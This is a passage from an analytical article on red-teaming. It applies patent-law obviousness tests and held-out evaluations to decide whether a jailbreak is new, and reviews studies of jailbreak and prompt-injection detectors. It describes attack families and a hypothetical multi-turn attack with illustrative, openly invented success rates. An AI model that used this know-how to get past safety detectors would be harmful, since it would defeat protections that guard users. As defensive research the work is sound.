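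A fair comparison gives each part, tested alone, the same number of attempts and turns as the combination. Language models often respond differently to the same prompt, so a combination that gets ten attempts will usually beat a part that gets one, even if combining adds nothing. In *In re Kollman* (1979), a US patent case about weedkillers, the applicants similarly tested each ingredient alone at the same rate as in their mixture.

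Small differences are weak evidence. If testers try A, B and the combination on separate samples of 100 requests each, the standard error of the gap between the predicted and observed rates is about 7 points. A score of 50% against a predicted 44% could easily be chance, but a score of 80% is very unlikely to be. De Corte and Ward note that about half of all mixtures will beat their predictions by luck even if no mixture has any special effect. An author who tests 20 pairs of techniques and publishes only the best one will therefore tend to report an interaction that isn't there. If A alone scores low by chance, the predictions for every pair that includes A will be too low, and those pairs will look better than they should.

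The formula is least useful when the components are already strong. If A succeeds on 90% of requests and B on 80%, the predicted rate for the combination is 98%, which leaves almost no room to detect an interaction. Testers can lower these rates by using a more resistant model or harder requests. The formula also doesn't apply to components that can't run alone, such as iterated local search, which needs another method to do the searching. Testers can only measure what such a component adds by removing it from the combination.

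### How patent law treats combinations

Patent examiners have long dealt with inventions made from old parts, and they ask two separate questions about them. The first is whether the invention is new. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Anticipation*, an earlier source shows that a claim is not new only if it alone contains every element of the claim. The European Patent Office's *State of the art under Art. 54(2)* also forbids examiners to combine separate sources when they judge novelty. The second question is whether the invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and to answer it examiners may combine sources.

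The leading US case is *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex* (2007), about a patent on an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor. One earlier patent described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot but no sensor. Others described sensors, and one advised mounting them on a part of the pedal assembly that doesn't move. Carmakers were switching to computer-controlled engines, which need such sensors. No single source contained the whole design, but the Supreme Court held that it was obvious, because an ordinary designer would have seen the benefit of adding a sensor to the older pedal.

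The Court also said that finding each part in earlier work isn't enough to prove an invention obvious, because nearly all inventions are "combinations of what, in some sense, is already known". It can be important to identify why a skilled person would have combined these parts, and the reasoning should be explicit.

Under the USPTO's *Examples of Basic Requirements of a Prima Facie Case of Obviousness*, an examiner who calls an invention an obvious combination of known parts has to find three things:

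- Earlier work contained every part.
- A skilled person could have combined the parts by known methods, and each part does the same job in the combination as it does alone.
- A skilled person would have recognised that the result was predictable.

A paving machine with a heater attached, for example, was an obvious combination because each part worked just as it would have separately. A battery made from known materials was not obvious, because earlier work had warned against using those materials in this way and the battery worked unexpectedly well. The European Patent Office makes a similar distinction in *Combination vs. juxtaposition or aggregation*, which gives the example of transistors. Each is essentially a switch, but together they can form a microprocessor that processes data.

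A critic who objects that all the parts of an attack are known should also explain why a competent attacker would have combined them and what success rate that attacker would have expected. If the combination does much better than that, it may be a recombination that wasn't obvious.

A strong interaction may have been expected, so it doesn't prove that the combination is new. The European Patent Office's *Synergistic effects* describes a decision holding that examiners must still ask whether the effect was obvious from earlier work. Conversely, a combination can be surprising even when its parts don't interact. The USPTO's *Evidence Must Show Unexpected Results* cites a case in which the effects merely added up, which counted as surprising because people would have expected the parts to interfere with each other. The same could be true of adding a cipher to a role-play prompt, if the cipher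 normally makes the story harder for the model to follow.

Sometimes the new discovery is the reason to combine known parts. In a case about the stomach drug omeprazole, protective layers for pills were already known, but nobody had recognised that the existing coating was damaging the drug, so nobody had a reason to put another layer between them. Similarly, an attacker who discovers that a model checks each message separately may have found a reason to combine two old techniques. That discovery could be new even if both techniques are in the prior record.

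The Supreme Court warned against hindsight, which is also a serious problem in judging attacks. A combination tends to look obvious to someone who already knows that it works. Reviewers can reduce this bias by asking experienced testers to predict the success rate before they see the result.

It is less clear who the "person with ordinary skill" should be now that agents can search a library of attacks. Claude and another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently combined ADC with LSGM, which suggests that the combination was easy to find. But when Claude combined LSGM with PGD, the result was poor. Trying such pairs was routine. The Court's opinion treats trying something as evidence of obviousness when the options are limited in number, identified and predictable, but the results of these pairs were not very predictable.

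Patent examiners also have a different purpose, which is to decide whether someone deserves a monopoly. A defender needs to know whether existing protections will hold, and an obvious combination of known attacks can still get past them.

### Thousands of new attacks from 20 parts

It can mean little that nobody has published a particular combination. For example, *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) collects 20 reversible ways of disguising text, such as Morse code, and applies several in sequence. If order matters and no disguise appears twice, there are 20 × 19 = 380 sequences of two and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 sequences of three. Thousands remain even after excluding the orders that make no sense.

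Most of these have probably never appeared in any paper, so they would pass a test that looks for the whole combination in one source. They are new in the same sense as a phone number nobody has dialled. Once someone has described the 20 parts and the rule for joining them, writing down another sequence takes no further insight.

Huang's results also suggest that combining the disguises adds little. For each of 320 harmful requests, a program tried 25 random sequences of disguises. At least one sequence worked on 84% to 91% of requests, depending on which of five models from 2024 it attacked. Trying each of the 20 disguises separately did about as well. A single random sequence had a low success rate, so most of the attack's success came from repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 8% per attempt would produce about 88% after 25 attempts.

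The 20 disguises together broke far more requests than any one of them did, and Huang takes this as a sign that different disguises often exploit different vulnerabilities. That may be right, but 20 attempts will usually break more requests than one even if they all exploit the same vulnerability. A better control would be 20 slightly different versions of the best disguise.

A record of known attacks should therefore have one entry for the whole family, listing its parts and the rule for joining them, not thousands of entries. A particular sequence should get its own entry only if it does much better than its parts do with the same number of attempts.

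### Attack T in pieces

T seems to have three components: it spreads a request over several turns, presents it as a language lesson, and gives each piece its own harmless purpose. Testers write a version for all eight combinations of these components, spend the same time improving each, and try each once on the same 100 requests. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Several turns | Language lesson | Separate purposes | Successes |
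|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 64 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 31 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 22 |
| Yes | No | No | 24 |
| No | No | Yes | 12 |
| No | Yes | No | 10 |
| No | No | No | 2 |

The language lesson hardly matters. Without it, T still succeeds on 60 requests, and a difference of four could easily be chance. The reviewers who argued about whether a lesson counts as a fictional setting were arguing about a component that T doesn't need. This also explains why the critic's first attempt at rebuilding T, which combines several turns with a known fictional setting, succeeds on only 33 requests.

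The other two components matter a great deal, and they work better combined than separately. The combination succeeds on 60 requests, while several turns alone succeed on 24 and separate purposes alone on 12. Trying each of the two separately on every request would succeed on about 33 if their successes were independent, and on only 36 even if they never succeeded on the same request.

Crescendo is a precedent for using several turns, but nobody has yet found a precedent for the separate purposes. The reviewer searches again and finds a 2025 forum post that uses separate purposes in a single message. Testers who have read the post and the Crescendo paper, but have not seen T, then build an attack from those two sources. It succeeds on 57 of the 100 requests.

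Every component that T needs has a match in the record as it stood on June 1, 2026, so the critic's recombination claim holds for that record. But no single source contains the combination, and it wasn't obvious how well it would work. Before seeing the results, five experienced testers predicted between 25 and 45 successes for several turns with separate purposes.

The author can still argue that T exploits a new vulnerability. The extra successes could come from a weakness that neither technique exploits alone, or the two techniques could simply work better together against a weakness that both already exploit. In the second case, a defence that fixes that weakness should also stop T.

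## Testing defences built on known attacks

If T is only a more effective way to exploit a weakness that known attacks already exploit, a defence trained on those attacks should stop it. Testers can check this directly, but they first need to know how well the defence stops other attacks it wasn't trained on.

### How the test works

1. Sort the known attacks into families, such as role-play or encoding.
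2. Train a defence on every family except one.
3. Measure how often it misses attacks from the held-out family, and how often it misses fresh examples of the families it trained on.
4. Repeat this with each family held out in turn, and then try the disputed attack.

The result is the difference between the two miss rates:

extra misses = miss rate on the held-out family − miss rate on fresh familiar attacks

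The fresh examples are needed because almost any defence does worse on prompts it hasn't seen, even familiar ones.

A defence built on known attacks should cope with a new attack that only recombines their parts, provided it has learned those parts and can recognise them in a new arrangement. But it can easily have memorised whole prompts instead, or fail to recognise the parts once they are rearranged.

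### The 2025 study of novel jailbreaks

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, ran this test on 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts from existing collections. Their best detector was a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018 often used to classify text. When all types of jailbreak could appear in the training data, it missed 1.7% of jailbreaks on average over 30 random splits.

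To hold out a type, the researchers had to know which prompts belonged to it. Only some prompts had labels, so the researchers trained more BERT classifiers on those and used them to label the rest, with accuracy above 80%. Five types were common enough to test.

| Held-out type | What the prompt does | Examples in the labelled set | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 38 | 0% |
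| Sudo mode | Claims to switch on unrestricted access | 22 | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to act as if someone had jailbroken it | 34 | 4% |
| Character role-play | Gives the model a role | 112 | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | Gives a moral reason for breaking the rules | 10 | 8% |

The detector missed ethical appeals nearly five times as often as familiar jailbreaks. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to ethical appeals being the least similar to the other types. The first three types in the table all claim some special privilege, so when one is held out, the detector still learns something about it from the other two.

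The training sets also differed in size. Role-play is the most common type, so holding it out removes the most training data, which may account for some of its 4% drop. But ethical appeals are rare, so holding them out removes very little data, and the size difference can't explain their drop, which is the largest in the table.

Chance might explain the 8% miss rate on ethical appeals, depending on how many were in the test. If there were 25, the 8% would be two misses, and a detector that misses 1.7% of attacks would miss at least two of 25 about 7% of the time. If there were 100, eight misses would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The automatic labels add more doubt, because mislabelled ethical appeals could have stayed in the training data.

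Even 8% is a small failure. One reason may be that these jailbreaks share a vocabulary. They often mention OpenAI or its policies, so a detector could catch an ethical appeal from those words without recognising the appeal itself. The study also left out prompts in other languages and strings of random characters, which are probably the attacks least like the rest.

### Other held-out families

Other studies have produced anything from near-perfect detection to almost none.

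In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a month of human-written jailbreaks from 2023, then retrained it every week on its own verdicts. They also tested it on prompts from the search programs GCG and AutoDAN, which were not in its data. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) wrote 5,441 artificial prompts and trained a detector without any injections that were encoded, split into pieces or written in other languages. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a defence against attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, and held out each family of these attacks in turn.

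| Study | Familiar attacks caught | Held-out attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | 98.3% | 92% to 100%, depending on the type |
| Piet and colleagues | 99.7% | GCG 12%, AutoDAN 9% |
| Akhi | 100% | Encoded 18%, split into pieces 88% |
| Nayan and colleagues | 91% to 100%, depending on the other traffic | 99.98% on average |

(Akhi's test had only eight attacks in other languages, too few to say much about.)

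These differences depend on what each defence looks for as well as on the attacks. The defence by Nayan and colleagues checks each message on its own and also looks for a chain of closely related questions within a session. Attackers who keep rephrasing the same request produce such a chain whatever words they use. Its success on the held-out families therefore shows that they share this behaviour with the others, but their techniques could still be quite different.

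Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests what a prompt does. It replaces the harmful request with ten others and checks whether a model answers them. This caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts, far more than the first detector. It caught 81.5% of the ordinary jailbreaks, which was worse than the first detector. Neither detector was trained on GCG prompts, since the second has no training data, yet their miss rates on GCG differed, so a miss rate can't be a property of the attack alone.

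Their study also split the data by date, which suits a dispute over novelty because the record of prior attacks has a cutoff date too. A detector that was never retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This slow rise suggests that the jailbreaks people shared in 2023 mostly changed in small steps.

### When a defence fails on something old

A defence can fail because it is brittle. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which judge whether text is safe, on paraphrases of chatbot responses. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. When a guard model had rated a response unsafe with high confidence, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. High-confidence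 "safe" verdicts changed less than 1% of the time. The study tested responses, so the rates for attack prompts may differ, but a defence this sensitive to wording could easily miss a reworded attack.

A detector's performance can depend more on the source of the prompts than on the kind of attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on the activations of language models, using 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Each detector was scored on the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. For one model, the score was 99.6% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training data, and 91.2% when they came from a collection the detector had never seen. Holding out every collection of the same kind lowered the score by only another 2.8 points.

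By that measure, about three-quarters of the total fall came from an unfamiliar collection. The estimate is rough, because some mixed collections could still supply attacks of the held-out kind. Plain harmful requests were an exception, with accuracy falling from 71% to 45% when both collections of them were held out.

Collections differ in format and style, and a separate classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. A detector might therefore learn that prompts formatted in a certain way are malicious. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, since removing the 14 features identified as shortcuts barely changed the score. Still, a detector will probably score somewhat lower on a new attack from a new source, even if the technique is old.

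This problem affects a result in Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Accuracy for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while one of IBM's models lost only 6.5 points. Many of the public prompts are harmless and only ten of the new ones are, so the two sets aren't directly comparable, but this difference can't explain Qwen3Guard's fall. Even if it correctly allowed every harmless public prompt, it must have caught more than 80% of the harmful ones, and it can't have caught more than 36% of the harmful new ones.

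Young suspects that some guard models were trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, since many present a harmful request as business or research. This kind of disguise is familiar, so Qwen3Guard's failure is weak evidence that the attacks were new.

### When a defence stops everything

A defence can also stop a new attack for a bad reason. After the first test, Akhi added 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data. The detector then caught 96% of malicious prompts in encodings it had never seen, up from 23%. From the attack results alone, it appeared to have learned to handle this family of attacks.

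But the detector now let through only 9% of harmless encoded prompts, down from 92%. Its training data had no harmless encoded prompts, so it had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of an attack. It would probably block a new attack that used encoding because of the encoding alone, whatever else was in the prompt.

Some published detectors are even less selective. One from the company deepset caught every attack in Akhi's main test but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. Xu and colleagues warn of an extreme case in which a defence gives everyone safe-looking but useless answers and still gets a high score.

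Small choices in setting up a defence can change how many attacks it catches. Fomin asked a Llama model to spot injections hidden in text such as emails and documents. With one set of instructions, it caught 11% of them and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. Told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%, including 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. Two reviewers using the same model with different instructions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about an attack. Before they test the disputed attack, they should agree on an acceptable rate of false alarms and adjust the defence to meet it.

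### Controls

If the defence misses paraphrases of known attacks as often as it misses the disputed attack, its failure probably has more to do with wording than with a new technique. Testers should check that the paraphrases still work as attacks with the defence switched off, because a change of style can make an attack much less effective, as in the work on role confusion.

**Untrained combinations of known parts** are attacks whose parts each appear in the defence's training data, but never together. They are the most important control in a dispute about recombination because they show how the defence handles attacks that are certainly recombinations. Suppose the defence misses 5% of fresh examples of familiar attacks, 30% of untrained combinations and 34% of examples of the disputed attack. The 29-point gap between familiar attacks and the disputed attack is not strong evidence of novelty,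 because 25 of those points also appear for untrained combinations, which contain no new part.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses combinations for training as well. It argues that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills, and reports that training a model on varied mixtures of those skills makes it much better at resisting unseen jailbreaks. We would expect this if later attacks were mostly recombinations. But a model that had become more suspicious of everything would also resist them, so the result needs the next control too.

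Testers should also keep some harmless requests that resemble the attack out of training, such as harmless encoded messages for an encoded attack or real language lessons for T. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a careful design that holds out one of seven attack families at a time, together with harmless activity from the same computers. Otherwise a detector could do well just by recognising the computer.

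If holding out a family removes 500 training examples, the comparison version should lose 500 random ones so that both train on the same amount of data. Akhi found that size made little difference, since accuracy was 76% with a quarter of the training data and 75.5% with all of it. But adding 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 67% to 96.5% on a test made up of the remaining attacks of those kinds and the harmless prompts. Testers should also train each version several times, because the standard deviation between runs was more than ten points for Akhi's two smaller models.

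It also helps to try several defences and to allow for the strength of each attack. Xu and colleagues measure a defence by the share of successful attacks that it prevents:

share prevented = (success rate without the defence − success rate with it) / success rate without the defence

The tests by Pu and colleagues show why both matter. On one model, their defence cut FlipAttack's success rate from 94% to 6%, preventing 93% of its successes. It prevented 99% of the successes of ReNeLLM, an attack similar to the defence's training data. R2D, a rival defence, prevented 93% of ReNeLLM's successes but only 66% of FlipAttack's. Someone who tested only R2D would have a much stronger case for calling FlipAttack new.

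### Four possible outcomes

The comparison with the record and the test against a defence answer different questions, so a defender needs both results.

| | The defence stops it | The defence doesn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged known** | Add some examples to the routine tests and work on something else. | Fix the defence. It may be brittle, or it may lack one of the parts. |
| **Judged new** | Check for false alarms, then try variants of the attack before relying on the defence. | Treat it as urgent. Collect examples, look for the weakness and consider a broad temporary block. |

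A known attack that gets through can do as much damage as a new one. It is usually easier to fix, because examples already exist and a few may be enough, as Akhi's 24 examples were for detection. But if a company's bug bounty pays only for novel attacks, the company may be slow to hear that a known one still works, because whoever discovers this has less reason to report it.

A defence that stops an attack that seems new may have learned something general, or it may have responded to an incidental feature that the attacker can remove. Testers can find out which by changing the attack's wording, format and length while keeping the part that makes it work.

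When a new attack gets through, a broad block can give defenders time to respond, but it also hinders harmless users, as happened after Anthropic repaired Fable 5.

### Attack T against two detectors

The remaining claim is that T exploits a new vulnerability. T succeeded on 64 of 100 requests with no defence, so the threshold is half that, 32 successes, against defences that stop both known translation attacks and known multi-turn attacks.

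Testers train two detectors that read the whole conversation. They train each on 3,000 attacks that were public before June 1, 2026, and on the same harmless conversations. Detector A's training data include translation attacks and multi-turn attacks. For detector B, they replace 300 of the 3,000 attacks with ones that use separate purposes in a single message, as in the 2025 forum post. Neither training set contains T, or any attack that combines separate purposes with several turns. The testers set both detectors to block 3% of ordinary harmless conversations.

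These are the invented results, as successes out of 100:

| Attack | No defence | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh translation attacks | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| Fresh multi-turn attacks | 46 | 5 | 5 |
| Paraphrased multi-turn attacks | 44 | 8 | 7 |
| Other untrained combinations of known parts | 52 | 12 | 11 |
| Attack T | 64 | 41 | 14 |

If the testers had used only detector A, the author would seem to be right. T succeeds 41 times, well above the threshold. A also handles paraphrases and other untrained combinations well enough that brittleness is not a good explanation for T's success.

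But detector B also stops both kinds of known attack, and T succeeds against it only 14 times, so the vulnerability claim fails. Detector A was missing a known technique. Once the testers supplied it, T did about as well as other untrained combinations, and the gap between 14 and 11 is small enough to be chance.

Detector B could have got this result by blocking anything that looks like a language lesson, so the testers also run both detectors on 100 real lessons. Detector B blocks six and detector A blocks four, so B isn't blocking everything that looks like a lesson.

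T is a known attack that detector B mostly stops but that usually gets past detector A. A company that uses detector A could have prevented most of those successes by training on a technique that had been public since 2025.
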